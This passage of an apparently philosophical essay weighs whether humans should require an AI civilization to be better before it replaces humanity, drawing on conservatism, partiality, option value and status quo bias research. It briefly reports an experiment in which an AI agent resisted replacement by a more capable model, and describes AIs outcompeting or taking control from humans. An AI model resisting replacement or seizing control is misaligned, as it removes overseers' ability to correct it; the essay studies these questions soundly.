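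The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* grants that the conservative principle is extremely intuitive, but objects that it turns a known irrational bias into a theory. The objection has some force, because much of the support for conservatism comes from our intuitions about cases like *David*, and a bias could produce the same intuitions. But the bias that experimenters have found extends to things nobody values for their own sake. According to Nebel, people buying a car tend to prefer whichever colour somebody has arbitrarily made the status quo. A blind attachment to the status quo would not explain why someone would let the genie move the traffic but would not let Michelangelo destroy *David*. Nebel warns that people may give the conservative principle too much weight and use it as a rationalization. He also thinks that injustice and harm usually matter more than preserving what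 is valuable.

A judge who refuses both replacements may seem to contradict herself, since she prefers humans to AIs in one case and AIs to humans in the other. Nebel answers with a model by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which preferences depend on a starting point. Let $H$ be the human civilization and $A$ the AI civilization, and let the subscript show which of them exists. Her preferences are then

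$$H \succ_H A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \succ_A H.$$

She would contradict herself only if she had both preferences from the same starting point.

### Extra value or a separate reason

Cohen's reason does not always raise the bar. Bader reads him as claiming that existing things really do have additional value, $\Delta$. If so, a judge who calls the two futures equally valuable has already included $\Delta$ in the human total. The AI future must have made up for it in some other way, so she has no conservative reason to demand more. Her bar is 1 on a scale that includes $\Delta$ and 1.2 on one that leaves it out.

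Two other explanations of Cohen's cases face the same difficulty. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that a consequentialist can account for many of them by treating historical significance as a source of value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that because we become attached to things that are part of our lives, and breaking these attachments hurts, we have a reason to favour a thing somebody is attached to over one nobody is attached to. But a judge can include both the historical significance and the pain in the expected value of each future, and she counts them twice if she also cites them as reasons for a higher bar.

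Bader finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect, and that this status is not an amount of value. Such a reason is not part of the value totals, so it could support a bar above 1 even after the judge has counted everything else.

The idea of additional value has another awkward consequence, because whatever replaces an existing thing gains that value too. Suppose either of two AI civilizations, worth 160 and 185, could replace a human civilization worth 150, and any civilization counts for 30 more once it exists. A conservative should reject the first AI civilization, because the human one counts for 180, and accept the second. But if the first takes over anyway, it counts for 190, and the conservative should refuse to replace it with the second, even though she should have opposed the takeover.

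People can oppose creating something and then value it once it exists, without being obviously irrational. A couple may have had good reason to wait before having a child, yet once the child is born they would not exchange it for the one they would have had later. Still, someone who opposes AI successors because she favors what already exists has to admit that, once created, the successors would soon deserve the loyalty she now feels toward humanity.

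### Generations that do not exist yet

In a peaceful succession, everyone alive today lives out their life, but the world loses human institutions and practices, and all later generations of people. It is doubtful whether Cohen's reason covers those generations. Pugh and colleagues note that what actually exists is particular human beings. Unless we can make sense of humanity as an existing thing, they say, this argument applies only to changes we make to ourselves.

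Cohen was willing to protect future things as well as present ones. Bader takes this to cover only things that will exist whichever option we choose. Neither future humans nor future AIs qualify, because the decision about succession determines whether they will exist.

The unborn can still matter indirectly. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. Respecting a forest's value commits us to planting new trees in it, because the old ones will die, but not to creating more forests. All Souls College likewise needs new fellows, although no future fellow has a claim to exist. If human civilization is a valuable thing that exists now, a conservative has reason to want more generations to keep it going.

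But AI heirs might be able to keep All Souls College going too. Suppose they moved in, looked after the library, elected new fellows and argued about the same philosophical problems. The college has survived the deaths of its earlier fellows, and perhaps it would survive the death of the last human one. A conservative who loves human institutions should object less to heirs who preserve them than to heirs who start afresh. If he objects equally to both, he must think human members are part of what makes these institutions what they are.

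Cohen cared about human nature as well as institutions. He imagined a man who gradually replaces his own flesh, including some of his brain, with perfect artificial parts, and he found the scene "ghastly". He would not have used genetics to remove all our bad traits, such as envy, partly because they are among the traits that make us the creatures we cherish.

Pugh and colleagues reply that we sometimes have to change one valuable thing to conserve another. In their example, a husband who wants to save his marriage takes a drug that reduces his pathological envy. Anti-ageing drugs would preserve people's senses, strength and ability to think. And if we could save humanity from destruction only by changing human nature, wanting to conserve humanity would be a reason to make the change. Humans have also become less violent and better at intelligence tests, and few people regret these changes.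 Pugh and colleagues therefore think that Cohen's view cannot support a sweeping objection to enhancement, though it may limit how we should enhance people. Their reply gives less support to AI succession, which would end human beings rather than conserve them in a changed form.

Pugh and colleagues also suspect that a thing's existence alone gives us little reason to conserve it. Suppose that Michelangelo has just finished a new sculpture and immediately thinks of a better one, which he could make only by destroying the first. This seems much less bad than destroying *David*, which people have long admired. They infer that our stronger reasons to conserve something usually come from the history we share with it. If they are right, a human judge who is reluctant to end human civilization will be less reluctant in the swapped case, because she shares no history with the AIs. She may be attached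 to her own civilization while believing that she respects whatever already exists.

### Taking the human side

Cohen argued for preserving human beings as they are both because they have a certain kind of value and because "they are us". The second reason is one of partiality, the extra weight we give to our own people, projects or kind because of our relation to them. Nina Panickssery appealed to partiality in the 2025 forum post *Why I am not a successionist*, which compares succession to replacing one's family with smarter, kinder and happier people. Most of us would refuse because they are our family, not because we believe they are better than anyone who could replace them.

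Bernard Williams defended a similar attitude in an essay called "The Human Prejudice". Drawing on it, Finneron-Burns argues that it would not matter from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots made the scientific discoveries and the art, but it might still matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. Williams imagined benevolent and fair-minded aliens who study us carefully and conclude that things would go better without us. Scott Alexander's alien fleet came to take the Earth's resources, so we could object to the theft. Williams's aliens have no such selfish motive, and he thought the remaining question for a human would be which side to take.

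In the swapped case, someone who sides with humans favours the newcomers, as Cleo does. A judge who values any good in a human life 1.5 times as much as the same good in an AI life has bars of 1.5 and 0.67, so she has a human premium of 1.5 and no incumbent premium. A follower of Cohen is closer to Ben, who favours whichever civilization is already there.

### Defending a place without proving it is deserved

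Some opponents of successionism appeal to a right of self-defense. They argue that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving, in neutral terms, that nobody else would make better use of the universe. On this view, people may pursue a goal simply because it is theirs, just as a family may stay in its home even if a visitor shows that a happier family could live there.

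If every lineage has the right to refuse to make way for another, the AIs in the swapped case have it too. A human who accepts this right should let them refuse, even if she privately hopes for a human world. The right therefore favors whichever lineage is already in place.

Critics reply that such a right might not keep humans in charge. The founders of an AI company could say that they too are pursuing their own goals, which include building our successors. Once built, the AIs could claim the universe for themselves on the same grounds. A rule against aggression would stop them from conquering us, but they could still slowly outcompete people without violating anyone's property rights. If nobody has to justify their goals, the future may go to whoever is strongest. Critics add that humans who rely on already being here are also relying on a kind of strength.

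These replies show that the right protects us only weakly, but they don't show that we lack it. For example, a shopkeeper has a right to stay in business even though she may lose all her customers to a rival.

Another objection is about who belongs to a lineage. Some people feel no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs, and regard neither as "us". They could still prefer having a baby to building a robot today, on the grounds that present-day robots are probably not conscious. Their indifference about the distant future is at least coherent, and nobody can argue them out of it by appealing to a kinship they do not feel.

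### The charge of speciesism

Barnett calls the wish to preserve our species for its own sake "human species preservationism". He argues that this view is speciesist because it discriminates by species and denies that a civilization of AIs that do not share human preferences could be equally valuable, even in principle.

A partial judge can deny the second part of this charge. A father who rescues his own daughter first can agree that the other children are just as valuable. Similarly, someone can accept that an AI future would be as good as the human one and still take the human side. Barnett's criticism applies to people who value AI lives less because of what AIs are, which someone with this view does not do.

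The first part of the charge is harder to answer. A racist could also admit that other races are equally valuable from the point of view of the cosmos, and say that his own race matters more to him. We would not accept that excuse, so saying that humans matter to us cannot be enough. Finneron-Burns thinks that human bodies are an essential part of humanity, and she acknowledges that people who hold this view have to explain why bodies are so important. Her explanation is the kinship we feel, but racists also feel kinship with members of their own race.

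A better reply is that racists deny other people things they have a claim to, but if we decline to create an AI civilization, no AI exists to lose anything. Similarly, a couple who decide to have a child instead of building an AI have not discriminated against anybody.

The judge with a human premium of 1.5 cannot give this reply in the swapped case, where she would end an existing AI civilization for a human one worth two-thirds as much. The AIs have the same claim against displacement as the heirs of an infertile humanity, and the only reason she could give them for displacing them is that they are not human. Her preference looks like prejudice once the AIs exist, although it seems innocent while they are only possible.

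She could avoid the charge by favouring humans only when nobody else would be displaced, and refusing to displace AIs for any less valuable human future. Her bars would then be 1.5 and 1, and she would be protecting the AIs out of respect for the claims of existing beings.

### What "humanity" picks out

A person loyal to humanity may not know exactly what she is loyal to. Finneron-Burns considers defining humanity as all living members of our species. By that definition, humanity survives if a catastrophe leaves only one man and one woman, who cannot rebuild the population. It also survives if a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, or if a totalitarian world government makes every life wretched. Finneron-Burns suspects many people would say humanity was over in all three cases.

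Finneron-Burns then considers defining humanity by what humans can do, such as reason, make art and science, and flourish. AIs could do all of this, so under that definition humanity might continue without any humans. She rejects that result and instead defines humanity by human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would end if AIs replaced us, whatever they could do.

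She adds that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Taken literally, this implies that if humanity became infertile, leaving AI heirs would be no better than leaving an empty planet. Kinship cannot support such a strong claim, because loving your family is a reason to save them before strangers, but not a reason to stop caring whether the strangers live once your family is gone.

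The swapped case separates two parts of her definition, bodies and culture. No humans have ever lived in that world, so AIs would raise the first humans, who would learn the AIs' languages and music. These humans would have bodies like ours, but none would speak Portuguese or play the cello. In the original case, the AIs who replace us might do both. The table gives the answers of three judges who would all say they are partial to humanity.

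| What the judge cares about | AIs replace humans | Humans replace AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies and the kind of life they make possible | AIs must offer more | Humans may offer less |
| Human culture, if the AIs would carry it on | An equal future is enough | An equal future is enough |
| The human civilization that actually exists | AIs must offer more | An equal future is enough |

Only the first judge gives extra weight to humans in the swapped case. The second doesn't object to AI successors who love our books, and might prefer them to biological descendants who had forgotten all of those books. The third judge is Eve, who loves one particular civilization and has no general wish for humans to exist.

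### The premium on a whole future

In ordinary life, we let people give much more weight to those close to them. Nebel describes a case in which two strangers are drowning and I could save both by taking a lifebuoy from my mother, who would then drown. Many people think I should not, even though two people die instead of one. Part of the explanation is that I would be killing my mother, which is worse than letting the strangers die. Even so, a person might conclude that loyalty can double the weight of a life, and that humans may therefore require an AI future to be twice as good as a human one.

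That conclusion would be too quick, because a whole future consists mostly of people to whom we have no personal relation. Suppose that a judge gives double weight to the next generation of humans because they are our children. The extra weight falls by half for each later generation, as the relation becomes more distant. If all generations have equal value and the future lasts for $N$ of them, her human premium is

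$$h = 1+\frac{1}{N}\left(1+\frac12+\frac14+\dots+\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\right).$$

$h$ is about 1.39 for a future of five generations and 1.02 for a hundred generations, or about 3,000 years. A judge who loves her descendants this way could care passionately about her grandchildren and still have almost no reason to require more than parity from AIs. To keep a premium of 2 for the whole of a long future, she has to be partial to humans as a kind, however distant they are from her, which is the form of partiality that most resembles speciesism.

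The conservative premium depends on how $\Delta$ grows with a thing's value, a question Bader raises. If $\Delta$ is always a fifth of that value, the bar is 1.2 for any future, however large. If it is a fixed 30, the bar is 1.2 for a future worth 150 but only 1.002 for a future worth 15,000. The fixed amount seems closer to Cohen's idea, because the people, colleges and works of art that exist today are a limited collection, and a long future would consist mainly of things that nobody has made yet. A conservative could instead say that civilization is a single existing thing and that its whole future is part of its value. But then she is protecting much value that does not yet exist, and it is hard to see why the equally large value of the AI future should count for less.

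According to Barnett, a species preservationist would accept a 100-year delay in curing ageing, during which billions more people would die, if it made human extinction one percentage point less likely. Suppose that 4 billion people would die because of the delay and that extinction would kill 8 billion. Lowering the risk by one point would save 80 million people on average. The delay is therefore justified only if the survival of the species is worth at least 392 billion lives on top of those 8 billion, since 1% of the 400 billion total is 4 billion.

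If extinction would leave the planet empty, the happiness of future generations could supply that value. If AIs with an equally good future would take our place, that value would have to come entirely from the fact that the future was human. In a human future of 4 trillion lives, 392 billion is slightly less than a tenth, so this preference may be less extreme than it sounds. A judge with a bar of only 1.1 would turn down an AI future with nearly 400 billion more equally good lives than the human one, though those AIs would then never exist and so could not object.

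## An irreversible handover when more could be learned

A judge with no loyalty to humans and no attachment to what already exists might still refuse to let AIs replace humanity this year, even if the AI future had the same expected value as the human one. The handover could turn out to be a mistake that nobody can reverse. If humans stay in charge for now, they can learn more about AIs and hand over later. Economists call the advantage of keeping such a choice open "option value".

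### Roads through forests

Two papers brought the idea into environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects whose environmental costs are uncertain, and argued that in some important cases the uncertainty is a reason to restrict them. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If the planners wait, they can still build the road if people turn out not to care about the forests, but if they build it and people later realise how much they valued the forests, nobody can bring them back for generations.

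Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes the simplest version, which has two periods. A planner decides now whether to develop a piece of land, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period she learns some fact $\theta$ that determines which use of the land is better. Let $B_1(\theta)$ be the later benefit of developed land and $B_0(\theta)$ the later benefit of preserved land. If she has left the land alone, she can choose the better use once she knows $\theta$. If she had to settle the matter in advance, she could only choose the use that was better on average. Option value is the difference between what she can expect in these two situations:

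$$\mathrm{E}\big[\max\{B_0(\theta),B_1(\theta)\}\big]-\max\big\{\mathrm{E}[B_0(\theta)],\,\mathrm{E}[B_1(\theta)]\big\}.$$

This is never negative, because choosing after learning something cannot hurt on average. It is zero if she learns nothing by waiting, or if nothing she could learn would change her choice. Fisher remarks that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done so. Henry argued that people who use averages this way make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

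"Option value" also has an older meaning that does involve risk aversion, so Arrow and Fisher called theirs "quasi-option value". The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. The economist Ben Bernanke concluded in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring the project would cost more than the information is worth.

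### Handing over now or later

Suppose the human future is worth 100. The AI future is worth 300 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, perhaps because the AIs would devote the planet to something pointless. Its expected value is 120, so a judge with a bar of 1 who had to decide once and for all would choose the AIs. But if she can first find out which kind of future the AIs would create, she can hand over in the good case and keep humans in the bad one. Her expected value is then

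$$0.4\times300+0.6\times100=180.$$

The option is worth 60 to her. All of that value comes from the 60% chance that the AI future would be worthless, in which case waiting saves a human future worth 100.

Waiting also means that the AI civilization starts later, so fewer of its members ever live. If the delay loses a tenth of the AI future's value, waiting yields $0.4\times270+0.6\times100=168$, still much more than the 120 from handing over immediately. Handing over immediately is better only if the delay would lose more than half of the AI future's value.

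Let $H$ be the value of the human future and $A$ the value of the AI future if it goes well, which has probability $p$. Let $d$ be the fraction of the AI future's value that a delay would lose. Handing over now yields $pA$, and waiting yields $p(1-d)A+(1-p)H$. The judge should therefore hand over now if

$$d\,pA\ \geq\ (1-p)H.$$

This is Bernanke's rule. The left side is the cost of deferring, and the right side is the value of finding out before it is too late. Dividing both sides by $dH$ gives

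$$\frac{pA}{H}\ \geq\ \frac{1-p}{d}.$$

The left side is the ratio of the AI future's expected value to the human future's, so the right side is the judge's bar. If the right side is below 1, her bar is 1, because she has no reason to accept a future worth less than the one she has. With $p=0.4$ and $d=0.1$, the bar is 6, so the AI future would need an expected value of 600, which requires it to be worth 1,500 if it goes well. The table gives the bar for other values.

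| Chance that the AI future goes well | Delay loses 1% | Delay loses 10% | Delay loses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Some of these bars are far higher than those of Ben, Cleo or Dan, although this judge has no bias and no special affection for anyone. If waiting had no downside, she would refuse to hand over before learning the answer, however wonderful the AI future might be.

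Her bar applies only to acting now. Once she has learned that the AIs would create a good future, she will accept that future if it is worth at least as much as the human one. The bar depends on how much she can expect to learn. If waiting has only an even chance of revealing the answer, her bar falls from 6 to 3, and if waiting will reveal nothing, it is 1. People who say "not yet" for this reason should be able to name something they hope to find out.

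### Option value in the swapped case

$H$ need not stand for humans. Suppose AIs run an established civilization worth 100, and a human civilization would be worth 300 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. If delay again reduces the replacement's value by a tenth, the judge will refuse to replace the AIs until the expected value of the human future is at least 600. Both her bars are 6, so by the formulas she has an incumbent premium of 6 and no human premium.

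She looks like an extreme version of Ben. We can tell them apart by asking what each would do if they had to decide now and no more evidence would ever come. She would accept a newcomer of equal expected value, while Ben would still ask for double. We could also offer them a trial handover that either side could reliably reverse. She would accept equal expected value here too, since she could go back if the newcomers disappointed her.

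A judge can mistakenly count the option to hand over later twice. In the example, the human future is worth 100 if humans stay in charge forever, and 168 if they stay in charge for now and keep the option. A judge who compares the AI future's 120 with 168 already has a good reason to wait, using a bar of 1. If she also requires the AI future to be worth six times 168, she counts the option twice. To apply the bar of 6, she must use 100 as the human future's value, which leaves the option out.

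A gradual handover lets people learn along the way. If small families shrink the human population over many centuries, people could change their minds at any time until the population becomes too small to last. The high bar would apply to the irreversible step, and people might take many earlier steps at parity. But the irreversible step could come long before the last births. If AIs already ran the courts, power stations and armies, even a few hundred million humans might be unable to regain control.

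### Who holds the option

Barnett's 2024 post about unaligned AIs led to an argument over whether delay keeps options open. One commenter replied that utilitarians should generally support work on making AIs share human preferences, even if its value to them is about neutral, and potentially a pause in AI development, because both preserve option value. If AIs turn out to matter morally, and it would be good for them to spread through the universe pursuing values that are not particularly human, the commenter argued, we can still let them do so.

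Barnett answered that this view of options arbitrarily prioritizes human values. In his view, the present generation can choose only what replaces it, not whether to postpone its replacement. People can die of old age over several decades and leave the world to other humans, or they can develop advanced AI and risk leaving the world to it, but perhaps live much longer and give their own values more power. He wrote that delaying AI is therefore "not a neutral choice", and that only someone who sees something great in the values of the human species would think it keeps options open.

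He is right that delay is not neutral, and $d$ could be large for anyone who thinks mainly of people alive now, some of whom will die of diseases that AIs might have cured. But the argument for waiting requires that humans would be fairly likely to allow an AI future if they discovered it would be good. It doesn't require human values to be great. Our children will probably be able to build AIs if they decide to, so replacing one human generation with the next leaves the choice open. Once AIs have replaced humans, the choice stays open only if the AIs are able and willing to restore humans.

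Another commenter wrote, more precisely, that waiting preserves option value from your own perspective only insofar as you think humanity will see things roughly as you do and make reasonable choices. Barnett agreed. Someone else expected thoughtful humans to converge, after reflection, on views close to that commenter's own, and expected AIs to agree less. A person who expects this has a good reason to leave the choice to humans.

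In this example, the judge can be rather pessimistic about people and still prefer to wait. Suppose that after learning what an AI future would be like, humans act on this knowledge with probability $c$ and otherwise stay in charge regardless. Waiting then yields $168c+100(1-c)$, which exceeds 120 as long as $c$ is above about 0.29. If the judge thinks humans would almost never hand over, however good the evidence, she should hand over now.

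Status quo bias can therefore eliminate the option value of waiting, which might seem to justify it. Dan's bar is 3 even when he knows everything, so he would turn down an AI future that he knew to be worth 270. He can't justify refusing today by saying that we might learn more, because in this example nothing he could learn would change his answer.

People also use option value to argue for reducing the risk of human extinction, since later generations could decide what to do with the future. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that if humanity is heading for an s-risk, meaning suffering on an enormous scale, things are already going wrong, and we can't count on the people in charge by then to prevent it. The post recommends spending some effort on improving the future in case we survive, not making extinction more likely. Its objection also applies to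 the choice of successors, because the humans who most ought to hand over control might be cruel or fanatical, and might be the least willing to do it.

A successionist can accept a version of the argument that doesn't favour humans. One commenter under Barnett's post suggested that we want to keep a range of trajectories possible, including a great evolutionary step beyond humanity. A weak or badly designed AI that took over too soon could prevent better AIs from ever existing. Anyone who looks forward to AI successors should therefore worry that the first AIs capable of replacing us may not be the best candidates. Another commenter compared locking in today's values to locking in those of 200 years ago, which might have left us with slavery. That comparison gives us a reason not to make human values permanent either.

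### Ants without instincts

The forum post that used the Lindy effect against successionism also argues that replacing humanity would be an error with "no going back". To show how a more intelligent successor could fail, the post gives the example of Ants 2.0, which have the bodies of ants and the intelligence of pigeons, but no instinct to dig nests, lay pheromone trails, sting predators or look after their young. Ordinary ants run a colony by instinct, and a pigeon's intelligence is not enough to work out how to do it. If Ants 2.0 replaced all ordinary ants, they would soon die out and leave no ants of either kind.

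The writer fears that a superintelligent AI might lack some unnoticed trait that evolution has given us. One possibility is the right amount of change between generations. An AI could stagnate forever if it modified itself too cautiously, or gradually deteriorate if it did so too eagerly. Destroying humanity is much easier than flourishing for a million years, so an AI could manage the first and fail at the second.

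The ants are an extreme example, since they lack nearly everything that keeps a colony alive, and an AI able to run a civilization would presumably have noticed that it needs power stations. Even so, waiting has option value because the AI future could have a flaw that nobody has noticed. The chance of such a flaw already lowers that future's expected value, so the judge can set a higher bar only because she might discover the flaw by waiting, while humans are still around to benefit. AIs in the swapped case would have the same reason not to hand over to humans, since they could not know whether the first humans they raised would learn to run a planet.

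A commenter asked why the AIs could not take control and leave some humans alive to help them out of a rut. The writer answered that the AIs' values might cause the rut, in which case getting out would mean doing something the AIs did not want, and humans would have to be in control to insist on it. As evidence, the writer cited experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which an AI agent resisted replacement by a more capable model even after learning that the new model had the same goals.

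### Bringing humans back

A handover is less final if the successors can reverse it. They might store human cells and embryos, grow children from them in artificial wombs, and teach the children from our libraries. The first of these children might still do well, though they would be raised without human parents or anyone else who had once been a child. Reversing the handover would be much easier with the small human communities that Shiller would allow to survive for the sake of diversity, because they would still be raising children and speaking human languages.

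It is less clear that AIs would want to restore us. In the example, a handover now gives 120, and waiting gives 168 after the loss from delay. Suppose that if the AI future turned out worthless, the AIs would bring back a human future worth 100 with probability $q$. A handover now would then give $120+60q$, which is at least as good as waiting only if $q$ is at least 0.8. The judge would be relying on the AIs to restore us in exactly the cases where they had turned out badly. AIs that cared about nothing valuable would have little reason to correct the mistake, and might not regard it as one.

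AIs that turned out well might also refuse to reverse the handover. Suppose a judge would not ask the AI heirs of an infertile humanity to make way for humans. She can't then call a handover reversible just because the AIs would have frozen human cells, since she thinks they would be right to leave the cells unused.

We could try to persuade our successors with the same argument. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, tells it to preserve humanity for now because it should expect to learn much more than it knows now, perhaps including new reasons to keep advanced biological life on Earth. The argument is sound if the AI cares about getting things right and could lose something by destroying us too early. Keeping a small planet full of humans would take very little of a galactic civilization's resources. But the argument only supports keeping some humans, which AIs could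 do while directing everything.

Reversibility may also differ between humans and AIs. If AIs can store exact copies of themselves, ending their civilization might be less final than ending ours. A judge who believed this, and who believed that humans would be willing to switch the AIs back on, could have a bar of 6 for AIs replacing humans and close to 1 for humans replacing AIs. The formulas would then give her an incumbent premium and a human premium of about 2.45 each, although she cares only about expected value and about which mistakes she can correct.

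### Doubts about consciousness

We could learn a good deal about AIs' values and abilities from more study, but perhaps less about whether they feel anything. Suppose the human future is certain to be worth 100, while the AI future is worth 150 if the AIs are conscious and nothing if they aren't. If the probability that they are conscious is 2/3, the AI future also has an expected value of 100.

The AI future's expected value of 100 already accounts for the chance that AIs feel nothing, so a judge who demanded 120 because of that chance would be counting it twice. A risk-neutral judge, who cares only about expected value, would be indifferent between the two futures if she had to choose today and could learn nothing more.

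A risk-averse judge is not indifferent, even though she has counted the doubt only once. She dislikes the gamble itself. Suppose she takes the square root of each possible value before averaging, so that a future four times as good counts only twice as much. The human future scores $\sqrt{100}=10$. The AI future scores $\tfrac23\sqrt{150}$, or about 8.2. To reach 10, a conscious AI future would have to be worth $x$, where

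$$\tfrac23\sqrt{x}=10,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=225.$$

An AI future with a two-thirds chance of being worth 225 has an expected value of 150, so her bar is 1.5.

In the swapped case, the AIs are the established civilization, and she is still unsure whether they are conscious. Their future, with an expected value of 100, again scores about 8.2. A certain human future worth 66.7 gets the same score, so she would accept humans at two-thirds of the AIs' expected value. Her bars of 1.5 and 0.67 give an incumbent premium of 1 and a human premium of 1.5. A judge who is partial to humans could have the same bars. To tell the two judges apart, we could ask both to suppose that the AIs are certainly conscious. This would remove the cautious judge's human premium but not the partial judge's.

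The answer changes when replacement is irreversible and the doubt can be resolved. Suppose researchers will eventually learn whether the established AIs are conscious, and that waiting would reduce the human future's value by a tenth. Replacing the AIs now yields 100. Waiting yields $\tfrac23\times150+\tfrac13\times90=130$, because the judge can leave the AIs alone if they are conscious and replace them if they are not. A risk-neutral judge should therefore not replace AIs at parity while she is unsure whether they are conscious. If researchers will never be able to tell, she no longer has this reason to keep the AIs and is again indifferent.

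The cautious judge would replace the AIs with a slightly less valuable human civilization when there was a two-thirds chance that the AIs were conscious. That is a strange sort of caution. She wants to avoid ending up with a world that contains nothing of value, but someone more afraid of ending a civilization whose members can feel the loss would leave the AIs alone.

### Caution in moral choices

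The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends risk aversion in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*. Longtermists give great weight to improving the distant future. Pettigrew accepts their view of which outcomes are good, and he accepts that acts should be judged by their outcomes. He argues that even then, morality does not require us to choose the act with the highest expected value, and may forbid it. He thinks we should use a rule that can give extra weight to the worse outcomes.

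One rule of this kind squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. A two-thirds chance then counts as only four-ninths, and a conscious AI future would have to be worth 225, since four-ninths of 225 is 100. The result is the same as with square roots, but the judge's reason is different. She accepts that a future worth 225 is 2.25 times as good as one worth 100, but she gives extra weight to the chance of getting nothing.

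This makes her view easier to defend against a further charge of double counting. If the numbers already measure how good the futures are, it is hard to see why four times as much good should count only twice as much. The judge may think that happy lives add less when there are already many of them, but then she should have given large futures smaller numbers in the first place, and the two futures would not have been equal.

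The best reason for caution is that humanity can hand over only once. Someone who takes many favourable bets will probably come out ahead, because wins make up for losses, but a single handover can't be offset in this way. Even with many Earths, the risk would be hard to spread, because AIs that felt nothing on one would probably feel nothing on the others. The judge is also risking a future that belongs to everybody, and many people would want her to be more careful with it than with her own savings.

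But caution gives up value that the judge herself recognises. She refuses an AI future that would be worth 200 if the AIs were conscious, even though its expected value is 133 and the human future is worth only 100. The difference is good lives that somebody would probably have lived.

A cautious rule may not favour humans either. As the title of Pettigrew's paper suggests, risk aversion can lead to the conclusion that we should hasten human extinction, because a long future might contain vast misery. The human future is also not certain to be worth 100. Suppose it had an even chance of being worth 200 or nothing, while the value of an AI future was somehow certain. The judge who averages square roots would then accept an AI future worth only 50, so her bar would be 0.5. Risk aversion favours the more predictable future, which people may too readily assume is the human one.

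The degree of caution can also matter more than the decision to be cautious. Barnett cites models by the economist Chad Jones of the trade-off between AI's benefits and the risk of extinction. If each doubling of people's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, large gains from AI can be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being levels off more quickly, so that even infinite consumption adds only a limited amount, the acceptable risk is much lower. It rises again if AI also helps people live longer. These models cover people's consumption, not the replacement of humanity, but a judge of succession will face the same difficulty, because "some risk aversion" could mean a bar of 1.1 or a bar of 10.

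Bostrom and Ord reply to arguments from risk that uncertainty also covers unexpected gains. Someone who counts what might go wrong with an AI civilization but forgets that it might discover pleasures or sciences beyond our imagination should indeed add those gains to its expected value. But the reply does not answer a judge who has already included them and gives losses more weight. Suppose a conscious AI future were equally likely to be worth 50 or 250, instead of exactly 150. The average is still 150, but the average square root falls from about 12.2 to 11.4, so the judge who uses square roots rates the uncertain future lower despite its large possible gain.

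Bostrom and Ord have a second reply to her. Even if morality calls for some aversion to risk, greater intelligence could protect humanity against pandemics and dangers we do not yet understand, so a cautious person might have reason to want enhancement as soon as possible. Similarly, an AI civilization would be immune to human diseases and might survive on planets where we could not. It would also have its own weaknesses, such as a software fault common to all its members. A cautious judge has to investigate which civilization is in fact safer before she can know whether caution is a reason for or against the handover.

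She could also reduce the risk by dividing the world equally between humans and AIs. If a world given entirely to conscious AIs would be worth 200, the divided world is worth 150 if the AIs are conscious and 50 if they are not. Its average square root is about 10.5, compared with 10 if humans keep everything and 9.4 if AIs replace them, so a judge who refuses to be replaced would still prefer to share.

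## Experiments that change which option is the status quo

Like the hypothetical judges discussed earlier who demand more of a newcomer, real people favour what is already in place. Psychologists and economists have measured this by offering different people the same options and varying which one they start with.

### Mugs, investments and electricity

In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students filled out a short questionnaire and received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate. They could then swap by raising a card marked "Trade". Because the gifts were assigned at random, about half of the students should have wanted to swap, but roughly 90% kept what they had.

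People who keep a gift when offered a trade may have become attached to it. *The disgust-promotes-disposal effect* (Han, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2012) describes a later experiment that left less room for attachment. People could exchange a box of unidentified office supplies for another unidentified box, and only 32% of those in a neutral mood did so. It is hard to grow fond of a box without knowing what is in it, though someone with no preference also has little reason to trade. Among people who had just watched an unrelated, disgusting film clip, 51% traded. People's answers about replacing humanity may also depend on what they happened to see beforehand.

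In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave people hypothetical choices. In one, participants imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose between investing it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some participants read that much of the money was already in one of these investments and that moving it would cost very little. Participants were much more likely to choose an investment if much of the money was already in it.

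A survey of electricity customers in California comes closer to the swapped case, because each group could choose the other group's status quo. Some customers had much more reliable service than others, and everyone chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep their own combination and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable one that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep their own combination and 5.8% chose the more reliable one that the other group had. But the customers were not randomly assigned to their service. People who are used to power cuts may have bought candles and generators, which would make reliable service worth less to them.

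Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, may explain part of the pattern. Bostrom and Ord illustrate it with a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that a programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble that would save the same number on average. When told that 400 would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. Someone who counts losses double may likewise judge succession differently if it is described as the start of an AI civilization rather than the end of a human one.

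### What held up

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's hypothetical choices with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They calculated that the original experiments had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the reported size. The bias appeared again in three of the four choices, which were how to divide a road safety budget, where to invest, and which college job to take, though it was weaker for investments than for the other two. The odds of choosing any given budget division were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the current division as when another one was.

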